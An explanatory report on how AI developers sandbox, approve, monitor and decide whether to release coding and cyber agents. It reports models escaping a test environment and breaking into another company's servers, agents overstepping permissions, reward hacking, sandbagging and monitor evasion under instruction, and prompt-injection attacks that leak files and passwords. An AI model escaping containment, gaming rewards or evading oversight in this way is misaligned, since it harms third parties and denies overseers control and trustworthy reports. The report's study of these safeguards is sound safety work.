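# How AI developers constrain and monitor the agents they deploy, and whether it is enough

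## What an AI agent is and what its developer controls

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent can edit files, run programs, send messages and change live systems, and it may work for hours while the person who set the task does something else. The developers that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, sell agents to customers, use them internally and run them in tests. They also restrict and monitor the agents' actions. The restrictions do not always hold. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

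Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system that decides for itself how to reach the user's goal "rather than following a fixed script". It describes an agent as having four parts. The model does the reasoning. The harness, the software around the model, gives it instructions and limits. Tools connect the model to services such as email or a company's expense system; without them, it could read a hotel receipt but not file the claim. The environment determines which files, websites and networks the agent can reach.

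### One task through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a small job. A user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces a piece of software. The harness puts this request at the end of a longer prompt, after the tools the model may call, OpenAI's standing instructions, a description of the sandbox (the isolated space in which commands run) and a note of the current folder. Each message in the prompt has a role that sets its priority, and the developer's messages outrank the user's.

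The model reads the prompt and produces more text. In Bolin's example it first writes some reasoning about the diagram, then a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which produces its next step. This loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call, in this case to report that it has added the diagram. The user answers that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the loop starts again with the full history in the prompt.

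A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the history grows too long for the model to process, the harness replaces it with a condensed version, so an instruction from the first hour of a long task may remain only in condensed form.

The model emits text, and a file or a server changes only when other software acts on that text. This matters for safety because a developer can check each request before the software carries it out. The check has to cover every tool, but Codex's sandbox covers only the command-line tool that OpenAI supplies. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside services, have to enforce their own limits.

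### The controls

A developer has five main ways to intervene, and they take effect at different points of the loop:

- Release comes before the loop starts. The developer decides whether anyone outside the company gets the model, and who.
- Tool access fixes what a tool call can reach. A Codex agent with no network connection could still edit the README but could not send it anywhere.
- Approval happens between the model's request and the harness's execution of it. A person, or a separate model acting as an automated reviewer, allows the action or blocks it.
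- Monitoring covers the reasoning, the actions and the tool results, either live, when a check can still stop the task, or afterwards from the logs.
- Shutdown ends a single run or takes a model away from its users altogether.

OpenAI's Codex documentation separates tool access from approval. The sandbox mode sets what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal example of shutdown. The company paused access to a model built for long tasks, which staff were trying out, after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

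Training changes which actions the model requests, while the developer's other controls limit the damage when it requests a bad one. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing to ask. The company reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones.

The company that trained an agent's model often does not control every part of the agent. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that almost all of them depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but many are made by firms other than the models' developers. Those firms choose the tools and write the harness, and their customers then set the permissions.

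### How fast agents gained the power to act

How much these controls must handle depends on what agents can act on. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, reports that the share of "action" tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites this increase as a reason for urgency.

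Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published through MCP and sorted them into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. The 27% and the 65% are shares of downloads. Of the tools that developers have published, only 36% are action tools; people simply download those far more. (A chart caption in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, puts the starting point at 24%.)

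Downloads count installations, and nobody knows how often an installed tool then runs. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers, the packages that contain the tools, and counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package. The starting figure also rests on little data, since MCP only appeared in November 2024. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The direction of the change still looks solid, because the action share rose even further among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. Total downloads went from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026, so the number of action tools installed grew much faster than their share.

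General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, also rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that let the agent act. These tools are harder to control because their risks are harder to describe in advance than those of a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency. An agent can use a browser to download a file it needs or a piece of malware, and a rule that allows or forbids the browser does not separate the two, so control depends more on approving and monitoring individual actions.

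Most of this activity is still software work, which accounts for 90% of downloads, and most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration. The exception is finance, where the number of MCP servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

### Customers, staff and tests

The same model can run under very different safeguards depending on who is using it and why. External deployment means use by customers, who get a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with content filters and a metered interface. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff may get a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and may be able to rewrite its instructions, let it modify experimental code or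 have it start training runs. Companies accept this because they know these users and control the environment the model runs in.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses a narrower definition that covers only models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure. An agent that summarises staff meetings would fall under Kwon and Casper's definition but not this one.

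Developers can apply strict controls to agents they use internally. OpenAI (2026) reports that its own staff run Codex in a mandatory sandbox, with a list of permitted network destinations, review of riskier actions and detailed logs. But this is the company's description of its own practice with a product it also sells, and it does not show how the company handles research prototypes.

Testers often remove safeguards on purpose, because they learn little about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to attempt one. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them with reduced refusals and without its production classifiers, the filters that block high-risk cyber activity in released products. That is a defensible way to measure capability, but it meant that protection depended mostly on the isolation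 of the test environment. A safeguard's good record in a product is also no evidence that a test without it is safe.

### Why an agent takes a harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about an automated reviewer for its coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The README job can illustrate them.

An overeager action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, an agent that lacks permission to publish its change finds a colleague's password in a settings file and uses it. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It might delete a branch, a parallel copy of the code, that it assumes it created but that the whole team uses. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in the README for any agent that reads it to send private files to an outside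 address. A misaligned model would pursue a goal of its own while appearing to work on the task.

Anthropic's internal log includes real cases of agents being overeager. One deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic wrote that it did not then see misaligned models in practice, though it tests every model for misalignment.

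These categories describe causes, not the size of the damage. OpenAI described the models in the Hugging Face breach as "hyperfocused" on solving the test they had been given. Pursuing an assigned goal by unauthorised means fits the definition of overeager action, although "overeager" understates the seriousness of breaking into another company. Overeager actions are hard to spot because they involve no hostile instructions or reasoning, only ordinary problem-solving that has gone too far.

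The list covers agents that act against their user's wishes but leaves out users who intend harm, such as a criminal who directs an agent to break into a network. User approval does not prevent this kind of misuse, so the developer has to rely on release decisions, refusals and monitoring.

### Judging a safeguard

A safeguard meant to block dangerous actions has a miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 10 dangerous actions and 1,000 harmless ones, and the safeguard blocks 8 of the dangerous actions and 50 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is 2 in 10, or 20%, and its false-alarm rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

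Even with that modest false-alarm rate, 50 of the 58 blocks were wrong, and the person handling them may stop taking them seriously. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer, because one that allowed everything would be right about 99% of the time. A stricter reviewer usually misses fewer dangerous actions but raises more false alarms. With a hundred such agents under the same reviewer, 200 dangerous actions would get through each week.

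Whether a miss rate is good enough depends on the standard. Three standards are in use, and none of them is the legal test of recklessness.

Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of real overeager actions in the company's test, and Anthropic wrote that whether this is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". The reviewer is a large improvement for a user who had switched off all approval prompts, and arguably a step back for one who reads every command carefully. Few users are that careful, since they approve 93% of prompts. It is fair to compare the reviewer with the practice it replaces, but a developer that ships an unsafe setting can then present almost any alternative as an improvement.

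A stricter standard is that safeguards should be proportionate to the possible harm. OpenAI applies this principle to its own use of Codex, where low-risk actions should go ahead without friction and higher-risk ones should stop for review. Srikumar and Nguyen want firms to apply it to monitoring too, so that an agent running compliance checks on loans gets more scrutiny than one summarising meeting notes. They argue that the level of monitoring currently depends on engineering budgets. A reviewer can meet the first standard but not this one, and Anthropic advises against using its reviewer in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Proportionate safeguards are difficult to set because someone has to judge the risk beforehand. OpenAI's test environment let the models do little except install software packages, which looks harmless, but the models got out through a flaw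 in the program that handled the packages.

The third standard is whether the developer can demonstrate any of this to an outsider. Only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy in the AI Agent Index had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, and the researchers found no third-party testing for 23 of all 30 agents. They relied on public information and letters to the developers, so some firms may have tested more than they published. Anthropic acknowledges that companies test their agents by their own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results. The gap is wider for agents deployed internally. Customers, researchers and journalists can find faults in a released agent without its developer's cooperation, but Kwon and Casper point out that this doesn't happen with a system that only staff use.

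## How developers decide whether and to whom to release an agent

The largest developers write their own policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, for deciding who may run an agent. These policies list dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and describe the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is detailed enough to follow a model through the process. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated at the framework's highest level.

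### From capability test to release

OpenAI first measures the most a model can do. It tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the strongest settings and the best available harness. For each automated test, the company decides in advance what score suggests that the model may have reached a threshold. If the result is unclear, it can order a "deep dive", such as an examination by human experts. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound, because the same model may do more with a better harness later.

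Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

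The company then compares these results with the two thresholds, High and Critical, that its framework sets for each of biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High makes an existing route to severe harm much easier and needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated Critical opens a new route and needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level.

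Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to cause harm. For Astra, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the cyber test its models were running when they broke into Hugging Face, and placed decoy targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, OpenAI recorded what the model did after an automated reviewer refused an action, and Astra never tried to get round the reviewer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

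These are large improvements, but the same overview reports that when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in a test, the model could do so without the monitors noticing. Nothing suggests that it did this unprompted, but this ability makes its clean scores somewhat weaker evidence.

The company next chooses safeguards against harm from malicious users and from a misaligned model, and writes a report on how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to defeat refusals. Classifiers and account monitoring have to deal with the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to all tool use by Astra's customers to guard against misbehaviour by the model itself.

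The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends release, further testing or different conditions. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI may bring in outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants them, but the framework gives nobody outside the company a veto.

Developers can approve an agent for only some users, or withhold some of its abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra went first to selected organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a smaller group of testers. Vetting users is a reasonable response to misuse, but it does much less about a model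 that misbehaves when its user is honest.

A model usually reaches the company's own staff before any customer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before each move to the next. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details:

- During research, the model stays in an isolated environment. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.
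- During internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure. The model first has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily OpenAI can monitor it.
- During external deployment, the users multiply and some of them try to cause harm. OpenAI runs more tests beforehand, publishes the results and has outsiders test its most capable models.

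OpenAI describes the step from research to internal deployment as a major change in risk. An "internal-only" model has fewer users than a public one, but it is not contained, because those users can connect it to the systems the company runs on.

### What the frameworks require of agents

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no threshold for autonomy. It classes "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction, as a research category, which OpenAI only studies. Autonomy matters only in combination with a high rating in one of the framework's three main areas. A model rated High or Critical in any of them needs a report on safeguards against misalignment, and one rated High in cybersecurity needs strong safeguards of this kind before large-scale internal use.

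OpenAI's framework does not list which tools an agent may use at a given level. OpenAI can use several arguments to show that a model could not do severe harm through misalignment, including that its permissions are restricted, that it has good values, that it follows instructions reliably, or that people and other models oversee it well. Restricting permissions is therefore optional, and so is monitoring. A significant new feature can trigger a new review. Connecting an old model to powerful new tools might count as such a feature, but the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

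OpenAI set firmer rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post from the summer of 2026. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the post requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring for all use with tools.

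A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written to meet legal duties and addresses the problem of agents more directly. It defines three tiers for loss of control. At the second, a model does long and complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. At the third, it surpasses the best experts and nobody can reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory and attaches no particular safeguard to any tier. The document covers internal use only "in some cases". OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its own chain of thought and could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. That resembles the second tier, but OpenAI does not place Astra in any tier in its release posts.

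Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which OpenAI cites as a parallel, also uses separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives more specific rules for agents. The most autonomous agents inside the company run in a sandbox or under an automated reviewer, and automated checks review changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, state the permitted targets in the prompt and use a live monitor that ends any run that strays. At the end of August, it was still writing companion rules for partners who use Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

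The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* deals with internal use more directly. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are manageable, before large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for accelerating AI research. It also proposes automated monitoring of a model's reasoning once the model becomes capable of deceiving its overseers, but leaves open what to do when the monitoring stops working.

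The largest gap in OpenAI's two frameworks, as they apply to agents, is that they cover only very large harms. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An agent that deletes a customer's database or breaks into one company would normally fall below both. OpenAI points out that it has other safeguards for smaller harms, but it has not published thresholds at which those would stop a release.

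### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic had also concluded that its own security exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and because the usual methods of access control and monitoring were no longer adequate for the company's internal agents. In early April its security team began a company-wide security effort that took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

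In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning after Mythos Preview showed signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training tasks. Such corrections are much easier to make before release than after it.

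Restricting access to a model reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but those who get access may face fewer limits than the public does. Some of Anthropic's early-access partners work with reduced cyber classifiers so that they can do defensive security work. Safety then depends heavily on how carefully each partner sets up its own environment, and Anthropic had not supervised this closely enough. Anthropic wrote that its spring security effort had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all."

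### The August pause and the release of Astra

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let the work resume piece by piece. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model that was not involved in the breach. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

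On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued under stricter controls. The company used the time to isolate its research systems better and to extend its monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It restarted the large run on August 28, gave Astra the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model two days later.

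It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept to its own framework. Under the 2025 version, the company should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. It cautiously treated Astra as possibly Critical before the tests were conclusive and accepted real delays, but it continued some of the work. As of August 18, it had promised the revision but not delivered it.

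OpenAI then judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The post sets two aims for a Critical model: to prevent attackers from using the model, and to quickly contain any unauthorised actions it takes. Astra did much better than Sol, but the post gives no pass mark for either aim.

OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It warned that its monitor might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API, the interface for other companies' software, stops.

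A second pause followed within weeks. The August work had improved detection but had not sealed the training environment. On September 20 an agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Its August rules required staff to pause within 30 minutes of an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they could show that it was a false alarm. If the rule applied to this alert, they far exceeded the limit. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

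Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, cites the company's record in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* as a reason to believe that it will slow down again when it has to. The record shows that OpenAI will delay valuable work, but also that OpenAI alone decides when the delay ends. Its framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

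### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back its next model for a different reason. On September 28, 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

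The first Astra was dangerous mainly because of its abilities, and OpenAI could limit who used them. Restricting GPT-6.1 Astra to trusted customers would not have fixed its behaviour, which was the problem with that model. The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can block a commercially important release. But the 2025 framework has no minimum score for alignment, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell or how much better its successor had to be.

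On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Developers would then make a formal decision during training, where the summer's trouble began, well before release. OpenAI treats full safety cases, of the kind used in other safety-critical industries, as a goal it has not reached.

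### Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released

Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released ("Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release", November 24, 2026). According to the article, both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

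OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Neither company disputed that there is a problem. Anthropic's point about internal use is sound, given how much an internal agent can access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had made the same case almost two years earlier in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It warned that agents used internally could sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company's control, and that tests before public release do nothing to catch this. A company that deploys a model only internally avoids misuse by customers, but it keeps the risk from the model itself, and the public can see less of that risk.

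### Learning from real use

The main argument for releasing models in stages, known as iterative deployment, is that real use reveals failures that tests miss. Testers can only test for problems they think of, and an agent on a long task will meet situations nobody planned for. If a small group uses the model first, the developer can find these failures while the damage is limited, turn them into new tests and train the model to do better. OpenAI drew this lesson from the internal trial of its long-running model, and reports that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in production.

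This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, and refusing to deploy a model anywhere would not answer it. Its weakness is that the developer learns while others may be harmed. Hugging Face took no part in OpenAI's test and had no say in whether it ran. METR objected that developers who build dangerous models in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent. It compared them with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which have to take strong precautions long before anyone uses the results.

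The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI in his newsletter, thezvi, for pausing the long-running model and describing its failures in detail. But he did not accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to models that will circumvent their restrictions to finish a task. Such models get better at escaping, so the developer would have to catch increasingly skilful attempts.

The argument for learning from use works well for failures that are frequent, easy to notice and reversible, such as an agent forgetting an instruction halfway through a long job. It works badly for the harms that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. One of the framework's criteria for a tracked risk is that the damage is either immediate or impossible to remedy, so the first failure could be catastrophic. For a model at the Critical level, the developer needs evidence of safety before release, and learning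 from use can only add to that evidence.

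## Tool access, sandboxes and human approval

The sandbox limits what a customer's agent can reach on a computer, and the approval policy sets when the agent must ask a person for permission. The operating system enforces the sandbox whatever the model writes, even when nobody is watching, but approval depends on a person reading each request before answering it.

### How the two controls fit together in Codex

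OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a manual page for Codex, describes the agent's defaults. Commands have no network access and can write only inside the workspace, which is the current folder plus some temporary ones. Within those limits, Codex reads files, edits them and runs commands without asking. It needs approval to edit a file outside the workspace or to run a command that uses the network.

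In the README job described earlier, Codex could add the diagram without asking for approval. It would need network access to publish the new version, so it would stop and ask the user. The user can approve that one action or, as OpenAI explains, approve the same type of action for the rest of the session. If the user refuses, the operating system keeps blocking the command, even if the model words it differently.

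Some folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including those that hold the project's version history and Codex's own settings. An agent that could edit its settings might loosen its own restrictions. When a folder has no version history, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode, presumably because the user would have no earlier copy to restore.

The cloud version of Codex runs in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. During setup, the container has network access and any passwords it needs to install software. OpenAI removes the passwords before the agent starts work, so a prompt injection cannot make the agent leak them. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

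A user can turn off approval and keep the sandbox. Codex then does what it can within the sandbox's limits without requesting approval. The "full access" option removes both controls, and OpenAI marks it "not recommended".

### Permission modes in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent has six permission modes, which Anthropic describes in its documentation:

| Mode | What Claude can do without asking the user |
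|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the working folder and run commands that only read |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands in that folder |
| Plan | Explore the project and write a plan, but normally make no edits until the user approves it |
| Auto | Most actions, with a separate model checking the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Only actions that are harmless or that the user approved in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest |
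| Bypass permissions | Almost anything, with no check |

Claude Code sessions started in Manual mode by default until August 14, 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Newer versions start in auto mode on every plan when a person is working in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Automated jobs still start in Manual mode. Since nobody is there to approve actions, Claude Code denies any that need approval unless the user has arranged another way to grant it.

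Claude Code also has a sandbox, which works independently of these modes. By default, Claude can retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. In bypass mode that retry needs no approval, so a user who wants a firm boundary has to turn on a stricter setting. In Codex, by contrast, turning off approval leaves the sandbox in place.

Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments without internet access, where the agent cannot damage the user's machine. Even in this mode, Claude Code prompts the user before running commands it recognises as deleting the user's home folder or the whole disk. The check can miss some of these commands, and users can turn off the prompt.

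### Google's Antigravity

Google's coding agent, Antigravity, appears to have looser defaults, though the evidence is mostly second-hand. The developer who blogs as DeepakNess quoted Google's documentation as stating that the sandbox for terminal commands was "currently disabled by default" and available only on macOS. In the command-line version, according to Vayghan's *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents*, users turn the sandbox on through a setting, and it then blocks network access by default.

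In August 2026 a user complained in the Google developer forum thread *Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode* that a fresh installation started in "Full access". The user had chosen to run commands in the sandbox, but sometimes found the setting back at "Always Proceed". This is one person's report, and it may describe a fault that Google has since fixed. But it fits an earlier finding by the security firm PromptArmor, reported in TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues*, that the agent ran commands automatically under certain default settings, which gave prompt injections a way to run code.

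DeepakNess turned the sandbox off soon after trying it because it kept asking him to run a repair command. Anthropic has a similar problem with its own sandbox, which it calls "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure it for each new capability. Making a sandbox that people will leave on is harder than making a strict one, which developers can do fairly easily.

### Least privilege

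The principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security, is that a program should have only the access its task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists it first among ten principles for managing agents. Their companion report on agents came out of a May 2026 conference in Singapore, and the contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, writing in their individual capacities.

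The companion report applies the rule more strictly to agents than to ordinary software. An agent's permissions should fit its current task, and any extra access should need explicit authorisation. For example, an agent that reads a customer database to compile a report should lose that access when it moves on to booking a meeting room.

Casper and Mindermann divide the work of constraining agents among several parties. The company that builds the agent should tie permissions to tasks and check each tool request before it runs. The organisation that deploys it should decide which actions need fresh authorisation and limit the agent's access to the host computer. Cloud platforms should supply isolated environments. The isolation has to cover both files and the network, because an agent restricted in only one can escape through the other.

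Google's published approach, as Casper and Mindermann describe it, is that permissions should follow the agent's task and the user's current intent. Codex's default settings meet this standard only roughly. They limit the agent to a folder, but an agent asked to correct one typo can still rewrite every other file in it. An installation that starts with full access would be hard to reconcile with Google's approach.

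The companion report recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk and reversibility of the action, because approving everything becomes impossible as agents take longer chains of actions. It cites a framework from Singapore's government that names four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. Developers could relax the requirements for agents that prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

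These are recommendations. Casper and Mindermann note that no enforceable regulation yet requires least privilege, and that the human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

### What gets through a sandbox

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from May 2026, describes how one of the company's sandboxes failed. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system. The virtual machine could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. Outsiders reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, which the sandbox allowed because Anthropic's address was approved.

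Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything a program can do through it. The company now blocks requests that do not carry the session's own credentials. It also observed that a component it had written itself had failed, while the well-tested standard components had held up.

A second case from the article shows why access limits matter even when a person is involved. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a task that looked routine but included an instruction to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. A safeguard that checks whether actions match the user's wishes had nothing to flag, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft.

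Isolation also makes agents harder to monitor. Corporate security software normally monitors activity on an employee's computer, but it cannot do so inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code originally let Claude read files without approval, but asked the user before Claude changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic's engineers, approval fatigue appeared within weeks. The more prompts people saw, the less attention they gave each one.

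Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracks how people's supervision changes as they get used to an agent. For Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions and see how long Claude worked, whether it needed approval and when the user interrupted. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents had made through Anthropic's API, but could not group these calls into sessions. Claude made the classifications that required judgement, such as how complex a task was, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data.

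People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, either on its own or because the user interrupts.

Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users are still supervising the agent. Anthropic argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which does not require approving every action.

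That is plausible, but the interruption figures are weak evidence that users are catching dangerous actions. Even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised the result as more freedom without much more intervention. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In others, they had all the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about stopping a harmful action, though some of the corrections may have done so.

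Interruptions can also come too late. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a database can finish much faster than a person can react. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly drifting from its task, but badly when a single command does the damage.

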